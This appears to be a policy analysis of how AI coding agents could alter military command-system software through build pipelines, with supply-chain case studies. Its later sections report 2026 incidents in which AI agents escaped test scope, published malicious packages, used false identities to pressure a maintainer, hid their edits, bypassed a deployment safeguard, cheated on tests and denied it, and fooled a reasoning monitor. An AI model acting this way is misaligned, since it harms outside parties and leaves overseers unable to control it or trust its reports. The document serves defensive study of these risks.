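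An agent without merge rights may still get its change merged through an automatic rule, such as one that accepts any library update that passes the tests. Where the factory uses continuous deployment, a merge is also a release, so permission to merge changes to the runway mapping is also permission to change it at every center that takes automatic updates.

Permission to edit pipeline definitions calls for more caution than permission to edit other files in the repository. An agent whose change falls below the minimum test coverage might lower the minimum by a few points to finish its task. A reviewer could easily accept that as routine maintenance, and the lower minimum would then apply to everyone's later work. The people who own the control gates should have to approve any edit to those gates, whoever proposes it.

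An agent can acquire deployment credentials that nobody decided to give it. Developers often keep passwords and access tokens (strings that programs use in place of passwords) in files on their machines, and an agent that can read those files can use the credentials in them. An assessor who looks only at the agent's official permissions would miss this access.

Settings also show only what the rules allow now. An administrator could remove the approval rule to rush out a release and restore it an hour later. The assessor therefore also needs the record of changes to the settings, preferably from a store that neither the developers nor the agent can alter. Written descriptions are a poor substitute, especially since Edwards says the department is piloting AI agents to automate parts of the ATO process, and an agent might eventually write the description of what agents may do.

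### Whose account the agent uses

A command-line agent often runs on a developer's computer and uses her login. Suppose it edits the runway mapping and submits the change. The commit has her name on it and is signed with her key, and the server records a connection from her account. When a planner reports the wrong lengths three months later, an investigator cannot tell from the repository whether she wrote the change, read it closely or let the agent finish it unsupervised. Her computer may hold a log of the session, if nobody has deleted it.

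An agent with its own account leaves a record separate from the developer's. If the factory learns that a model version handles units badly, it can list every change the agent made while using that version and examine those first. The factory can also suspend the agent without locking out the developer, and limit the agent to two repositories when the developer needs twenty.

The separate account has to exist on the server. In Git, the most common repository system, anybody can set the author's name on a commit, so the label "agent" is weak evidence that an agent wrote it. The server's record of which credential was used to submit the commit is better evidence. Some agents also list themselves as co-authors in the commit message, which helps, but a developer can turn this off or delete the line.

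Giving an agent its own account can weaken the review of changes. Many factories require someone other than the author to approve a change. If the agent is the author, the developer who gave it the task can approve work that no second person has seen. Had the agent worked under her account, she would have needed a colleague's approval. The factory has to treat the agent and the person directing it as one author when it applies this rule. It also has to record who that person was, because several developers may share one agent account.

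### AI-written code from suppliers and open-source projects

A factory that allows no agents will almost certainly still release AI-written code, because much of its software comes from elsewhere. Sandelin (2026) illustrates this with an imagined command-and-control system in *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?*, an essay in War on the Rocks. The vendor's developers use AI tools to write parts of the application. The application relies on open-source frameworks, which rely on hundreds of packages that volunteers maintain with the same tools. The operating system and drivers are developed in similar ways. Sandelin, who works on AI for command and control at NATO's communications agency but writes in his own name, argues that nobody in this chain records which code a person wrote and which an AI generated.

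How much the factory can find out about how code was written depends on how the code reaches it. A contractor who works in the government's repository leaves commits there, and the factory can require separate accounts for the contractor's agents. A commercial product usually arrives as a finished package without its development history. An open-source library has a public history, but a contributor who used an AI tool may not have mentioned it. A software bill of materials does not help, because it normally lists each component's name and version but not how it was written.

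No reliable figure exists for how much of a defense system's code is written by AI. Sandelin cites a statement by Microsoft's chief executive in April 2025 that AI had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of the company's repositories, but notes that nobody can verify it. He also cites GitHub's claim that its Copilot tool writes 46 percent of the code in files where developers have switched it on. Both companies sell AI coding tools. Still, given these figures, any system built on current commercial and open-source software very likely contains some AI-written code.

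Sandelin points out that many coding tools rely on the same few models. If one of those models had a hidden flaw, it could put similar faults into unrelated products. This is a better reason to want to know which supplier code was written by AI than a belief that such code is worse, which is not necessarily true. With records of where code came from, a factory could search for those faults without having to examine everything.

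### Whether a ban could work

Sandelin concludes that a defense organization cannot enforce a ban on AI-generated code. Finished code carries no mark of its origin, so inspectors cannot tell whether AI wrote it. The organization also cannot trace its supply chain far enough to ask the people who wrote the code. Its own developers have reason to break the rule because using the tools helps them finish more work and earn praise. A ban would then lead developers to hide their use of the tools, which would end any logging of it.

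This is convincing about code but less so about agents inside a factory. A factory can refuse to give an agent an account and block outside AI services from its network. On an air-gapped network, a developer can reach only the models installed there. She could still bring in code that an AI wrote elsewhere, but the AI could not run commands or open merge requests inside the pipeline. The factory can therefore enforce a ban on agent permissions, though not on AI-written text.

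A 2026 ban illustrates the difference between restricting an AI model's use and finding the code it has already written. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply chain risk. This barred the Pentagon from using Claude and limited contractors' access to it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In August a federal judge ruled the designation "illegal and baseless", according to DefenseScoop. While the designation was in force, the department could close accounts and put conditions on contractors, but it had no comparable way to find the code that Claude had already written in open-source libraries.

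The 2026 instruction instead permits AI-written code, subject to human review and testing, and requires records of the models involved. Sandelin holds that such records work only if the tool makes them as it generates the code, and he doubts that anyone in the supply chain has an incentive to keep them. Under the instruction, that doubt applies less to government factories, where an official can make the records a condition of using the pipeline. The instruction also removes a developer's main reason to lie about using AI, because admitting that she used an approved tool does her little harm.

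But people can ignore a duty to keep records just as they can ignore a ban, and an assessor cannot tell from the code that an entry is missing. A contract can extend the duty to a vendor, but the vendor's suppliers may know no more than the government does, and volunteers who maintain a free library have no contract with anyone. The records are therefore useful for finding code that a known model wrote, but the lack of an entry does not prove that a person wrote the code. Sandelin asks for records from suppliers for a similar reason, that even an imperfect trail narrows a search.

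### What is not public

No public document shows whether AI coding agents work on air operations center code, or on the integration layer of any command system. Code.mil mentions Kessel Run only as an example of a software factory. DVIDS's *C3BM launches software developer student pipeline* (2026), a military news report on training for airmen who write software at Kessel Run and related units, mentions the programming languages Python and Java but no AI tools. Neither source is evidence that Kessel Run or its vendors don't use AI tools.

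The department has also not published how many of its developers use coding agents, which agents it has approved for Secret networks, or what permissions any factory grants them. It is not public whether the companies that maintain and modernize the air operations centers must disclose their own use of such tools. A factory with a continuous authority to operate could add an agent without a new authorization or an announcement, so the lack of news is weak evidence that none is in use.

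## Working out an agent's indirect write access to the integration layer

Since the public record does not settle where coding agents work, a reviewer has to work out from a factory's own arrangements whether an agent could change the integration layer. The argument that it could has three premises:

1. The agent can alter a repository.
2. The pipeline turns accepted changes to that repository into running software.
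3. That software carries or translates data between command applications.

If all three are true, the agent can affect what commanders see and what orders their systems receive, even though it has no account on any of those systems. This conclusion is only about what is possible, and an agent with this access might make only harmless edits for years. It might not be able to write and send its own orders, but it could change how the software handles the reports and orders that people send.

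### What each premise requires

The first premise is true of an agent that can merge changes by itself. It is also true of one that can only propose changes, as long as somebody accepts them, though that agent shares its access with the reviewer. Testing the premise requires a list of every repository the agent's credentials can write to. DoW's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, the code.mil guide with the six autonomy levels, warns that AI tools with access to repositories or pipelines "inherit significant privilege". The list should therefore come from the server's settings rather than from a description of the agent's job. An agent used to tidy up one display may also be able to write to a shared repository of message formats because the developer whose login it uses can.

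The second premise holds only if there is an unbroken route from the repository to the fielded system. Where a factory runs its own software, a merge may be enough. Where it delivers to a system with a separate authorization boundary, the premise is true only of the versions the receiving side installs. A reviewer can check the route by working backwards from, say, a container running at an air operations center. Its digital fingerprint should lead to the build that produced it and then to the merge that started the build. The dates in the build and merge records also show how much time people had to intervene.

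Whether the third premise is true depends on what the software does, and the best public evidence is for Kessel Run. When Kessel Run delivered KRADOS, its suite of linked planning applications, Katz and Ising quoted Steven Wert, then the official responsible for the Air Force's digital programs. He called the suite a first step in "machine-to-machine connections" that could eventually link the centers with wings, tactical units and other services. That was an ambition in January 2021, and how much of it exists today is not public. To assess a particular repository, a reviewer needs a list of interfaces. The authorization boundary diagram that the DoD criteria require is a good place to start, but it may stop at the first outside system, and a tanker plan can pass through several.

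The conclusion also holds only if the receiving applications use the wrong data before a person or an automatic check finds the fault.

For Kessel Run, the second and third premises have reasonable public support and the first has none. The public record therefore shows that whoever can change the code has a route to the command system, but not that any AI agent can change it. A reviewer inside the factory could settle this quickly, but would have to check each repository separately, since an agent without access to one may have access to another.

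### The kinds of change and their effects

*Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments*, 2023 guidance from the US agencies NSA and CISA, describes how an attacker who has compromised a pipeline can alter its configuration, the infrastructure code or the source code, or add a malicious component. An agent with the same permissions can make the same changes, and can do damage with any of them by mistake.

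The table splits these routes further. "Propose" means opening a merge request.

| Kind of change | Permission the agent needs | Check that should see it | Effect if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application logic | Propose edits to one application | Unit tests, peer review and trial by users | One application calculates or displays something wrongly |
| Data mappings and message formats | Propose edits to the integration code or shared formats | Tests that send known messages and compare the output with the right answer | Every application that reads the field gets the wrong value, or rejects the message |
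| Access rules | Propose edits to the files that list who may read what | Security assessor, and tests with both permitted and forbidden users | Somebody sees too much, or a planner loses data without warning |
| Third-party components | Propose edits to the list of components | Component scan, and a list of approved sources | A flaw or an outsider's code runs with all the rights of the service |
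| Infrastructure as code | Propose edits to the files that describe servers and networks | Configuration scan, and review by the network's owner | A connection opens, closes or leads to the wrong data source |
| Tests | Usually the same permission as for the code they test | Review of every altered or deleted test | Later faults pass |
| Pipeline definitions | Often the same permission as for the code, unless the factory separates them | Approval by the pipeline's owner, and comparison with a signed version | Checks stop working for every later change |

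Changing what a field's value means in a message format is much more dangerous than renaming the field, although it may take a shorter edit. Receiving applications will probably reject messages with a renamed field, and users will complain within minutes. If the name stays the same but the value's meaning changes, every application accepts the message and works with wrong information.

In a command system, an access rule that is too strict can be just as harmful as one that lets somebody see too much. If a display loses permission to read reports from one squadron, that squadron's aircraft disappear from the screen. No error message appears, so to the commander it looks like a day with fewer aircraft.

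A new component should appear in the software bill of materials, so comparing the lists from before and after a change is a useful check. But NSA and CISA warn that attackers can manipulate these lists and other pipeline records, so nobody should assume they are accurate. A factory can reduce this risk by generating the list on a server that the agent cannot alter.

The Department of War's 2026 instruction requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality". An access rule plainly belongs in that category. It is less clear whether a conversion of runway lengths does, and the instruction doesn't list what counts. The instruction also requires explicit review of other AI-written code, including a search for logical errors and subtle bugs, but does not expressly require a human reviewer. The factory should therefore decide in advance which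 mappings are critical, because a developer in a hurry is unlikely to put a one-line unit conversion in that category.

### Why tests and pipeline definitions matter most

A faulty mapping still has to pass the tests, but a faulty edit to a test changes the check on every later version of the mapping, including versions written by people who don't know about the agent. The faulty edit also tends to last longer. Once a planner reports wrong data, the team can restore the old mapping within hours, but the weakened test may stay in place for months because it doesn't prompt complaints itself.

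Changes to pipeline definitions can also cause what Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call a "circular verification failure". The pipeline often tests a proposed change using the definition contained in that change. If an edit makes a failed test trigger a warning instead of stopping the pipeline, the pipeline runs under the new rule, finishes and reports success. This result is not evidence that the edit was sound, because the edit helped determine what counts as success.

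Agents do edit pipeline definitions. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined about 33,600 changes that five coding agents proposed to open-source projects and found that 2,383 of them, about 7 percent, altered these definitions. The projects merged 68 percent of these changes and 72 percent of the others. Builds succeeded about equally often, in 75.6 percent of runs with a pipeline change and 74.9 percent without. Ghaleb concludes that the agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code. The build figures support this only weakly, because a pipeline can run successfully after an agent edits it without still checking everything it checked before.

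Soualhi and Suleiman studied 26,999 merged changes from June and July 2025 and selected those that altered both an application and the infrastructure that builds or runs it, most often a pipeline definition. Of the agents' changes of this kind, 43 percent in one dataset and 56 percent in another were merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, typically in about half an hour. The figure for comparable changes by people was 19 percent.

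These numbers should not be applied to a military factory, because they come from public projects and from agents that are now more than a year old, and the comparison with people rests on about 80 matched pairs for each group. The study also excluded authors' reviews of their own work, so a developer may have read her agent's change carefully before merging it without the study counting that as a review. Still, the figures make it doubtful that reviewers will give an edit extra attention just because it changes the pipeline. To get that attention, a factory has to require it before a merge.

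Banning agents from editing tests would be too strict, because new features need new tests. A change to an existing test is suspicious when it comes in the same merge request as a change to the code that test covers. The pipeline can run the old tests on the new code and show the reviewer which ones now fail. Each failure may have a good reason, but the reviewer will know which failures to ask about.

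### An invented example: translating aircraft status

Imagine a service that collects reports on the state of aircraft. Each base uses its own codes, and the service translates them into "available", "limited" or "down". "Limited" means that an aircraft can fly but has a fault, such as a broken radar, that rules out some missions. Twelve applications receive the translated messages. Nine of them read the status, including the air-tasking application, in which planners assign aircraft to missions. The other three use only the aircraft's location.

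The air-tasking application lists only aircraft marked "available". Planners complain that the list omits limited aircraft, some of which could fly simple missions. An agent assigned the ticket edits the shared mapping to translate "limited" as "available". It also changes the test that checked for the old translation. Every test passes, and the missing aircraft appear. At a base with 20 aircraft, of which 12 are available, five limited and three down, the planners now see 17 available.

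The agent has made the change requested in the ticket, but it has also removed the fault warning from eight applications whose users never complained. The table compares this edit with three others to the same service. In this invented factory, a developer must approve every merge request, and a security assessor must also approve changes to access rules.

| Edit | Permission the agent needs | Approvals | Applications affected |
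|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a notice that only the air-tasking application displays | Open a merge request in the service's repository | One developer | 1 |
| Translate "limited" as "available" | The same | One developer | 9 |
| Remove four planning tools from the list of permitted recipients | Open a merge request in the access-rules repository | One developer and a security assessor | 4 |
| Let a release continue after a failed test | Open a merge request in the service's repository, which also holds the pipeline definition | One developer | None at first, then up to 12 when a later change is faulty |

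The notice, the status mapping and the pipeline edit need the same permission and one approval each, even though the notice affects a line of text and the pipeline edit could expose all 12 applications to the next mistake. The removal of four tools gets the most scrutiny, though it affects fewer applications than the status mapping. This happens because the factory sets approvals by which repository a change is in, and that is a poor indicator of the change's consequences.

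A count of applications is only a first estimate of the harm. An error that reaches only the air-tasking application could be worse than one that reaches all 11 others if those produce weekly statistics. The count also leaves out anyone who receives the error indirectly. If planners assign an aircraft with a broken radar to a mission that needs one, the mistake enters the air tasking order and goes to units that have never received a message from the service.

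The agent could also have resolved the planners' complaint more safely by changing the air-tasking application to list limited aircraft with their faults, which would have affected one application instead of nine. When an agent edits a shared mapping to satisfy one group of users, the reviewer should ask whether the change belongs in that group's own application.

### Objections to the argument

Many agents can only propose changes, and a person decides whether to merge them. This safeguard works when the reviewer understands the data and has time to check the change, no automatic rule merges it, and the build server keeps its passwords away from unapproved code. It fails when approval is a formality. In the invented example, a person approved the edit, but her screen showed a satisfied ticket and a list of passed tests, and nothing about the eight other applications.

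Defenders of the present arrangements also point out that many developers work on networks separate from the classified ones. An agent on an unclassified network cannot watch what its change does on a Secret one, adjust it or use a stolen password there. But separation does not stop the finished software, which the factory sends across on purpose. DoW's guide addresses this by requiring a team that writes code at IL2 and deploys it at IL5 to meet the IL5 constraints on its products. It also calls for teams to track AI-written tests, configurations and infrastructure definitions from their creation at the lower impact level. The defenders' argument is strongest where the receiving side tests the software with its own data and installs it only if the results are right.

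A third reply is that interfaces check the data they receive, but the checks can miss a false value in a valid format. The Department of War instruction requires input validation, which it groups with protection against injection, an attack that inserts commands into a program through its data. These checks work well against malformed messages and impossible values, such as a runway 80 kilometres long. But "available" is a valid status, so a format check accepts it for an aircraft with a broken radar. To catch this error, a check must compare the translated status with the base's original report. Even that comparison is of little use if the agent may edit both the comparison rule and the mapping in the same repository.

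Operators may notice bad data because they know their aircraft and airfields well. If the service marked all 20 aircraft at the base as down, somebody would telephone within minutes. A false count of 17 available aircraft, however, would look normal. A careful planner might check it on a second screen, but if that screen uses the same service, it will show the same 17. The agreement would look like confirmation, even though both numbers come from the same faulty line of code. The base's maintenance crew would probably discover the error when they received the order, after the planners had built the day's missions around it.

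This problem gets worse when planners have less time to notice it. In 2021 Katz and Ising described Kessel Run's vision of a "Dynamic Tasking Order" for targets outside the planned air tasking order, which would send plans to the forces as quickly as new information arrives. Commanders have obvious reasons to want this speed, but a system that worked as described would cut the time in which a planner may question a number from hours to minutes.

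Any of these objections can defeat the argument for a particular system, though none does so in general. An agent has very little power to do harm unnoticed if it can only propose changes to a mapping, someone in the factory who knows the data reads each proposal, and the receiving center compares the output with original reports.

### Settings that narrow an agent's reach

The usual starting point is a protected branch, where the server refuses direct changes to the shared version and accepts only merge requests that meet set conditions. NSA and CISA recommend a two-person rule, under which no developer can add code without another developer's approval. This helps against an agent using a developer's password or a thief who has stolen one. The server should also cancel an approval if the agent makes further edits afterwards.

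The factory can then assign owners to sensitive files, since common repository systems let a team name the people who must approve changes to a particular folder. For pipeline and infrastructure files, Soualhi and Suleiman recommend named owners, a ban on automatic merging, and approval from at least one human who did not write the change. The file that names the owners needs an owner too, or an agent could propose a new list that only an ordinary reviewer would see. For the status service, the factory should also assign owners to the shared mapping and its existing tests, and include the air-tasking team among them.

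Separating owners works better when their permissions are separate too. According to NSA and CISA, developers who write source code do not need permission to change the build environment, and engineers who run the builds do not need permission to edit the source code. An agent should have at most one of these roles. The simplest way to enforce this is to keep pipeline definitions in a repository to which the agent cannot write. The pipeline then tests each proposed change under the approved definition, even if the agent's branch contains a different one, which avoids the circular result.

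Signing keys should be kept where neither the agent nor the scripts it writes can read them. A separate signing service can hold the key and sign only packages from an approved build. If an agent could use the key directly, it could sign a package that had never been through the pipeline, and the receiving side could not easily tell. NSA and CISA also recommend signing the pipeline's configuration and verifying the signature throughout the process, so that an unapproved edit stops the build. They advise investigating any failed signature check, since the cause may be a small configuration fault or a larger breach.

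The agent's own credentials should grant as little access as possible and expire soon. A token that allows merge requests in one repository for an hour is enough for the aircraft-status ticket. If the agent leaves the token in a log, it will be useless to anyone who finds it the next day. NSA and CISA recommend temporary credentials where the platform offers them, and advise teams never to pass passwords through the pipeline in plaintext. They also advise destroying temporary test servers after use, since a forgotten server gives an attacker another way in.

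In the invented example, these settings would have kept the agent from loosening the pipeline and ensured that somebody from the air-tasking team saw the edit to the status mapping. An owner of the mapping could still have misunderstood the edit and approved an incorrect mapping. The settings could also slow the work. If the owners of all 12 applications had to approve every edit to the service, a simple correction could take weeks, and people would start to approve without reading. A reasonable compromise is to ask all the affected owners only when an edit changes what a shared value means.

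The Department of War's guide asks teams whose components go into a larger system to report their decisions about agents to the program, whose architects can judge the combined effect. This is useful in the integration layer, because the team that maintains a small translation service may not know who depends on it. The department's instruction also tells organizations to treat pipelines as critical infrastructure and protect them "commensurate with mission impact". For the status service, that means protecting the pipeline to the same standard as the air-tasking application, even if the service is only a few hundred lines long.

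Written settings can differ from what the server enforces. The same instruction requires continuous or periodic adversarial testing of running applications, pipelines, infrastructure scripts and repositories. A reviewer can ask the testers to include a test from the agent's account, in which they propose a harmless edit to a pipeline definition, try to merge it without the owner's approval and check whether the server blocks the merge.

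## Weighing the evidence from supply-chain attacks and agent incidents

For years, attackers have used trusted build and update systems to deliver harmful code, sometimes doing great damage. The evidence that AI agents might do something similar is newer. Most of it dates from 2026 and comes from cybersecurity tests in which people had told the agents to break into something.

### SolarWinds and xz

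In 2020, thousands of organizations installed a backdoor, a hidden way into their systems, through a routine update to SolarWinds' network-monitoring program, Orion. The US government later named Russia's foreign intelligence service as the attacker. The intruders had altered SolarWinds' build system so that it added their code while assembling the product. The source code in the repository was unchanged, so reviewing it would not have revealed the backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the compromised update with its genuine key.

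The tainted updates went out between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed one. The attackers went further into only a small share of these customers' networks. In February 2021, the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those affected by this deeper intrusion. FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, discovered the backdoor in December 2020. Its staff had started investigating because somebody registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account.

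The Army's rule that builds should be reproducible would help against this kind of attack only if someone repeats the build on a server the attacker doesn't control and compares the results.

The attackers behind the xz backdoor gained access by winning the maintainer's trust, not by breaking into a server. xz is a small compression tool that most Linux systems include, and for years a single volunteer maintained it. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful fixes. In 2022 other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed him to share control, which he did. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that could have let its owner take over affected servers.

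Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He looked for the cause and published a warning on March 29, 2024. By then the compromised versions had reached mainly test and fast-moving editions of Linux, not the stable editions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

A factory that imported xz in early March 2024 would have received a well-known component from its usual source. Its software bill of materials would have listed the new version correctly, and a vulnerability scan would have found no entry for it. After March 29, its staff could have used the same list to find every copy within minutes.

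No scan caught either backdoor before release. In both cases, someone outside the project noticed a small anomaly in a running system and was curious enough to investigate.

### Attacks on the tools that write code

Attackers have since targeted AI coding tools. On October 29, 2026, they placed a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The copy was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). It was designed to give the attackers lasting access to developers' machines. Cursor said that on most Mac and Windows machines the extension lacked the permissions to turn on the remote login it needed.

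The attackers' route to the extension is the more useful part of the story for a software factory. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attackers used it to copy stored records of coding-agent sessions. Some records still contained credentials, which the attackers used to enter Cursor's internal tools. They later used a stolen internal credential to replace the extension.

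The department's guidance is for teams to log every action an agent takes. Investigators need those logs, but the Cursor case shows that an intruder can also find passwords in them that open further systems. A factory has to remove credentials from its agent logs and protect the logs about as well as it protects the repository.

A criminal group called TeamPCP has also attacked Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs reach AI models. In each case the attackers used stolen credentials within hours, according to *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, an article by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks. The attack on Trivy is especially awkward because a pipeline runs its scanner on every change and relies on the result, so a compromised scanner can give attackers a way into the pipeline.

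Military software factories have reason to expect the same interest from foreign intelligence services. In their 2023 guidance, CISA and the NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, described software pipelines as attractive targets. In the SolarWinds attack, a foreign service compromised a commercial product that had government customers. A factory that supplies software to air operations centers would give that service a much more direct route into military systems.

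### Agents that attacked outsiders without instructions to do so

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking.

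In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, went outside the exercise. The 19 actions weren't independent, because most were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

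That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The xz volunteer had faced similar pressure, but the xz attackers spent more than two years on their effort, while all the activity that AISI found took place within four days.

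Agents also left instructions where they expected other AI coding tools to read and follow them. One publicly offered to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. In a software factory where one agent writes code and another reviews it, the agents could similarly pass instructions to each other through text in a shared repository.

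AISI's security staff noticed the activity on July 28, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. The unsanctioned behavior had begun on July 25, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

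Anthropic had disclosed its own cases on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its staff searched 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

One of these cases was a supply-chain attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's own security systems removed it. One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which had installed the package to check it for malware. The agent obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to enter the company's database. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by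 July 30 had noticed an intrusion.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The first search had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, so a factory that searches its logs for an agent's past misconduct should first check that the logs are complete.

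In the best-known case of that summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, rather than a connection someone had left open, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the escape on July 21, and Anthropic responded by starting a search of its own records two days later. This incident is the most relevant one for a factory that lets agents run commands in a sandbox and treats the sandbox as sufficient protection.

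On August 4, OpenAI disclosed another case, which its testing partner Irregular had found, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

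### How often agents overstep

A handful of incidents can't show how common the behavior is. To measure it without endangering anyone, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises for AISI and ran each one five times (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). Other AI models simulated the networks, websites and people. In most scenarios, the agent began with a summary of its earlier failed attempts, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers again switched off the cyber safeguards.

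GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. These figures include attempts that the simulated maintainers blocked, although Help Net Security describes the runs as completed attacks.

The researchers then took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of runs with an attack fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Anyone who deploys an agent should give it a clear instruction like this, since it prevented most of the attacks, but attacks still occurred in about one run in twelve.

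In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgment. In 44 percent of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting in its written reasoning that the message was probably automatic. Agents that work unattended in a pipeline often receive such messages. A factory's server should therefore block any important action until a named person approves it.

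These percentages don't predict how often an agent would attack somebody during ordinary work. The researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out the behavior, and Souly and colleagues think some of it may have occurred because the model recognized the simulation. OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of it. The comparison between models is more informative, since GPT-5.6 Sol showed the behavior far less often in similar scenarios.

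OpenAI reports the opposite trend in everyday settings. It found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to exceed its access or get around controls when browsing or doing office work. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and concluded that Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than Sol. Both sets of results can be right, because AISI gave the models hard hacking problems after repeated failures, while OpenAI tested them on normal work.

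The coding simulation is the closest available evidence to what happens in a software factory. It produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, against 73 for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by Socket, which sells software supply-chain security. In one flagged case, Astra changed a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard, the kind of edit that would weaken a control gate. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

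If a factory made 4,000 deliveries a year, as a founder claimed for Kessel Run, and an agent did one task for each, a rate of one serious flag per 1,600 tasks would produce two or three a year. This estimate is rough because a flag in a simulation isn't a harmful release, a different company's tasks may produce flags at a different rate, and a busy factory would probably give its agents far more than one task per delivery.

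Agents also break rules to pass tests. AISI reported in July that every model it examined attempted to cheat in some of its cyber tests by doing something prohibited or out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often did not admit it when testers asked them afterwards. Asking an agent whether it weakened a test therefore cannot replace comparing the old test with the new one.

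### Whether the models or the test conditions were to blame

A factory can avoid these incidents by configuring its systems properly if they came mainly from careless test conditions, but if they came from the models, installing a model introduces the problem into the factory.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising" because AISI's staff had provided an open internet connection and disabled the filters. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but had not explained how they could use the internet. AISI accepted part of this criticism. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made it look impossible for the agents to complete the task without going outside the permitted networks. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended,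 so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic revised its explanation of its own incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its makers intend. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed them to both poor operational security and two faults in the models. In September Anthropic described the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

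Its strongest evidence came from rerunning the malicious-package case with altered details. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation that the model had simply misunderstood where it was.

In a simulated copy of this case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

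The company also checked which of its defenses would have caught the original incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this behavior. A monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the malicious package because the monitor also accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. Like a reviewing agent in a pipeline, that monitor was an AI system reading another system's account of its work.

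Neither Anthropic nor AISI found an agent pursuing an aim of its own. The agents were trying to finish their assigned tasks by means nobody had authorized. The 2026 incidents therefore provide little evidence about the gravest possibility, that an agent might secretly work towards its own ends. They are better evidence of a more mundane risk, that an agent with a difficult ticket will reach a control gate it can't pass honestly and look for a way around it. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks encourage this. A factory could reduce the risk by letting an agent give up on a ticket and hand it to a person, and by treating that as an acceptable result.

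### Ordinary flaws and poisoned training data

Far more faulty code will come from ordinary mistakes than from agents that attack someone. Older studies cited by the National Academies found security weaknesses in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of AI-written code. Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, reported in 2025 that more than 100 AI models given 80 programming tasks introduced a known type of security flaw in 45 percent of cases.

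Veracode picked tasks that could easily go wrong, so the flaw rate across all AI-written code should be lower than the rate it found. It also tested models on single pieces of code, while an agent can run a scanner and fix what it finds. But Veracode counted only security flaws, and there seems to be no good public measurement of the errors that matter most in the integration layer, such as a wrong unit or a status code with a changed meaning.

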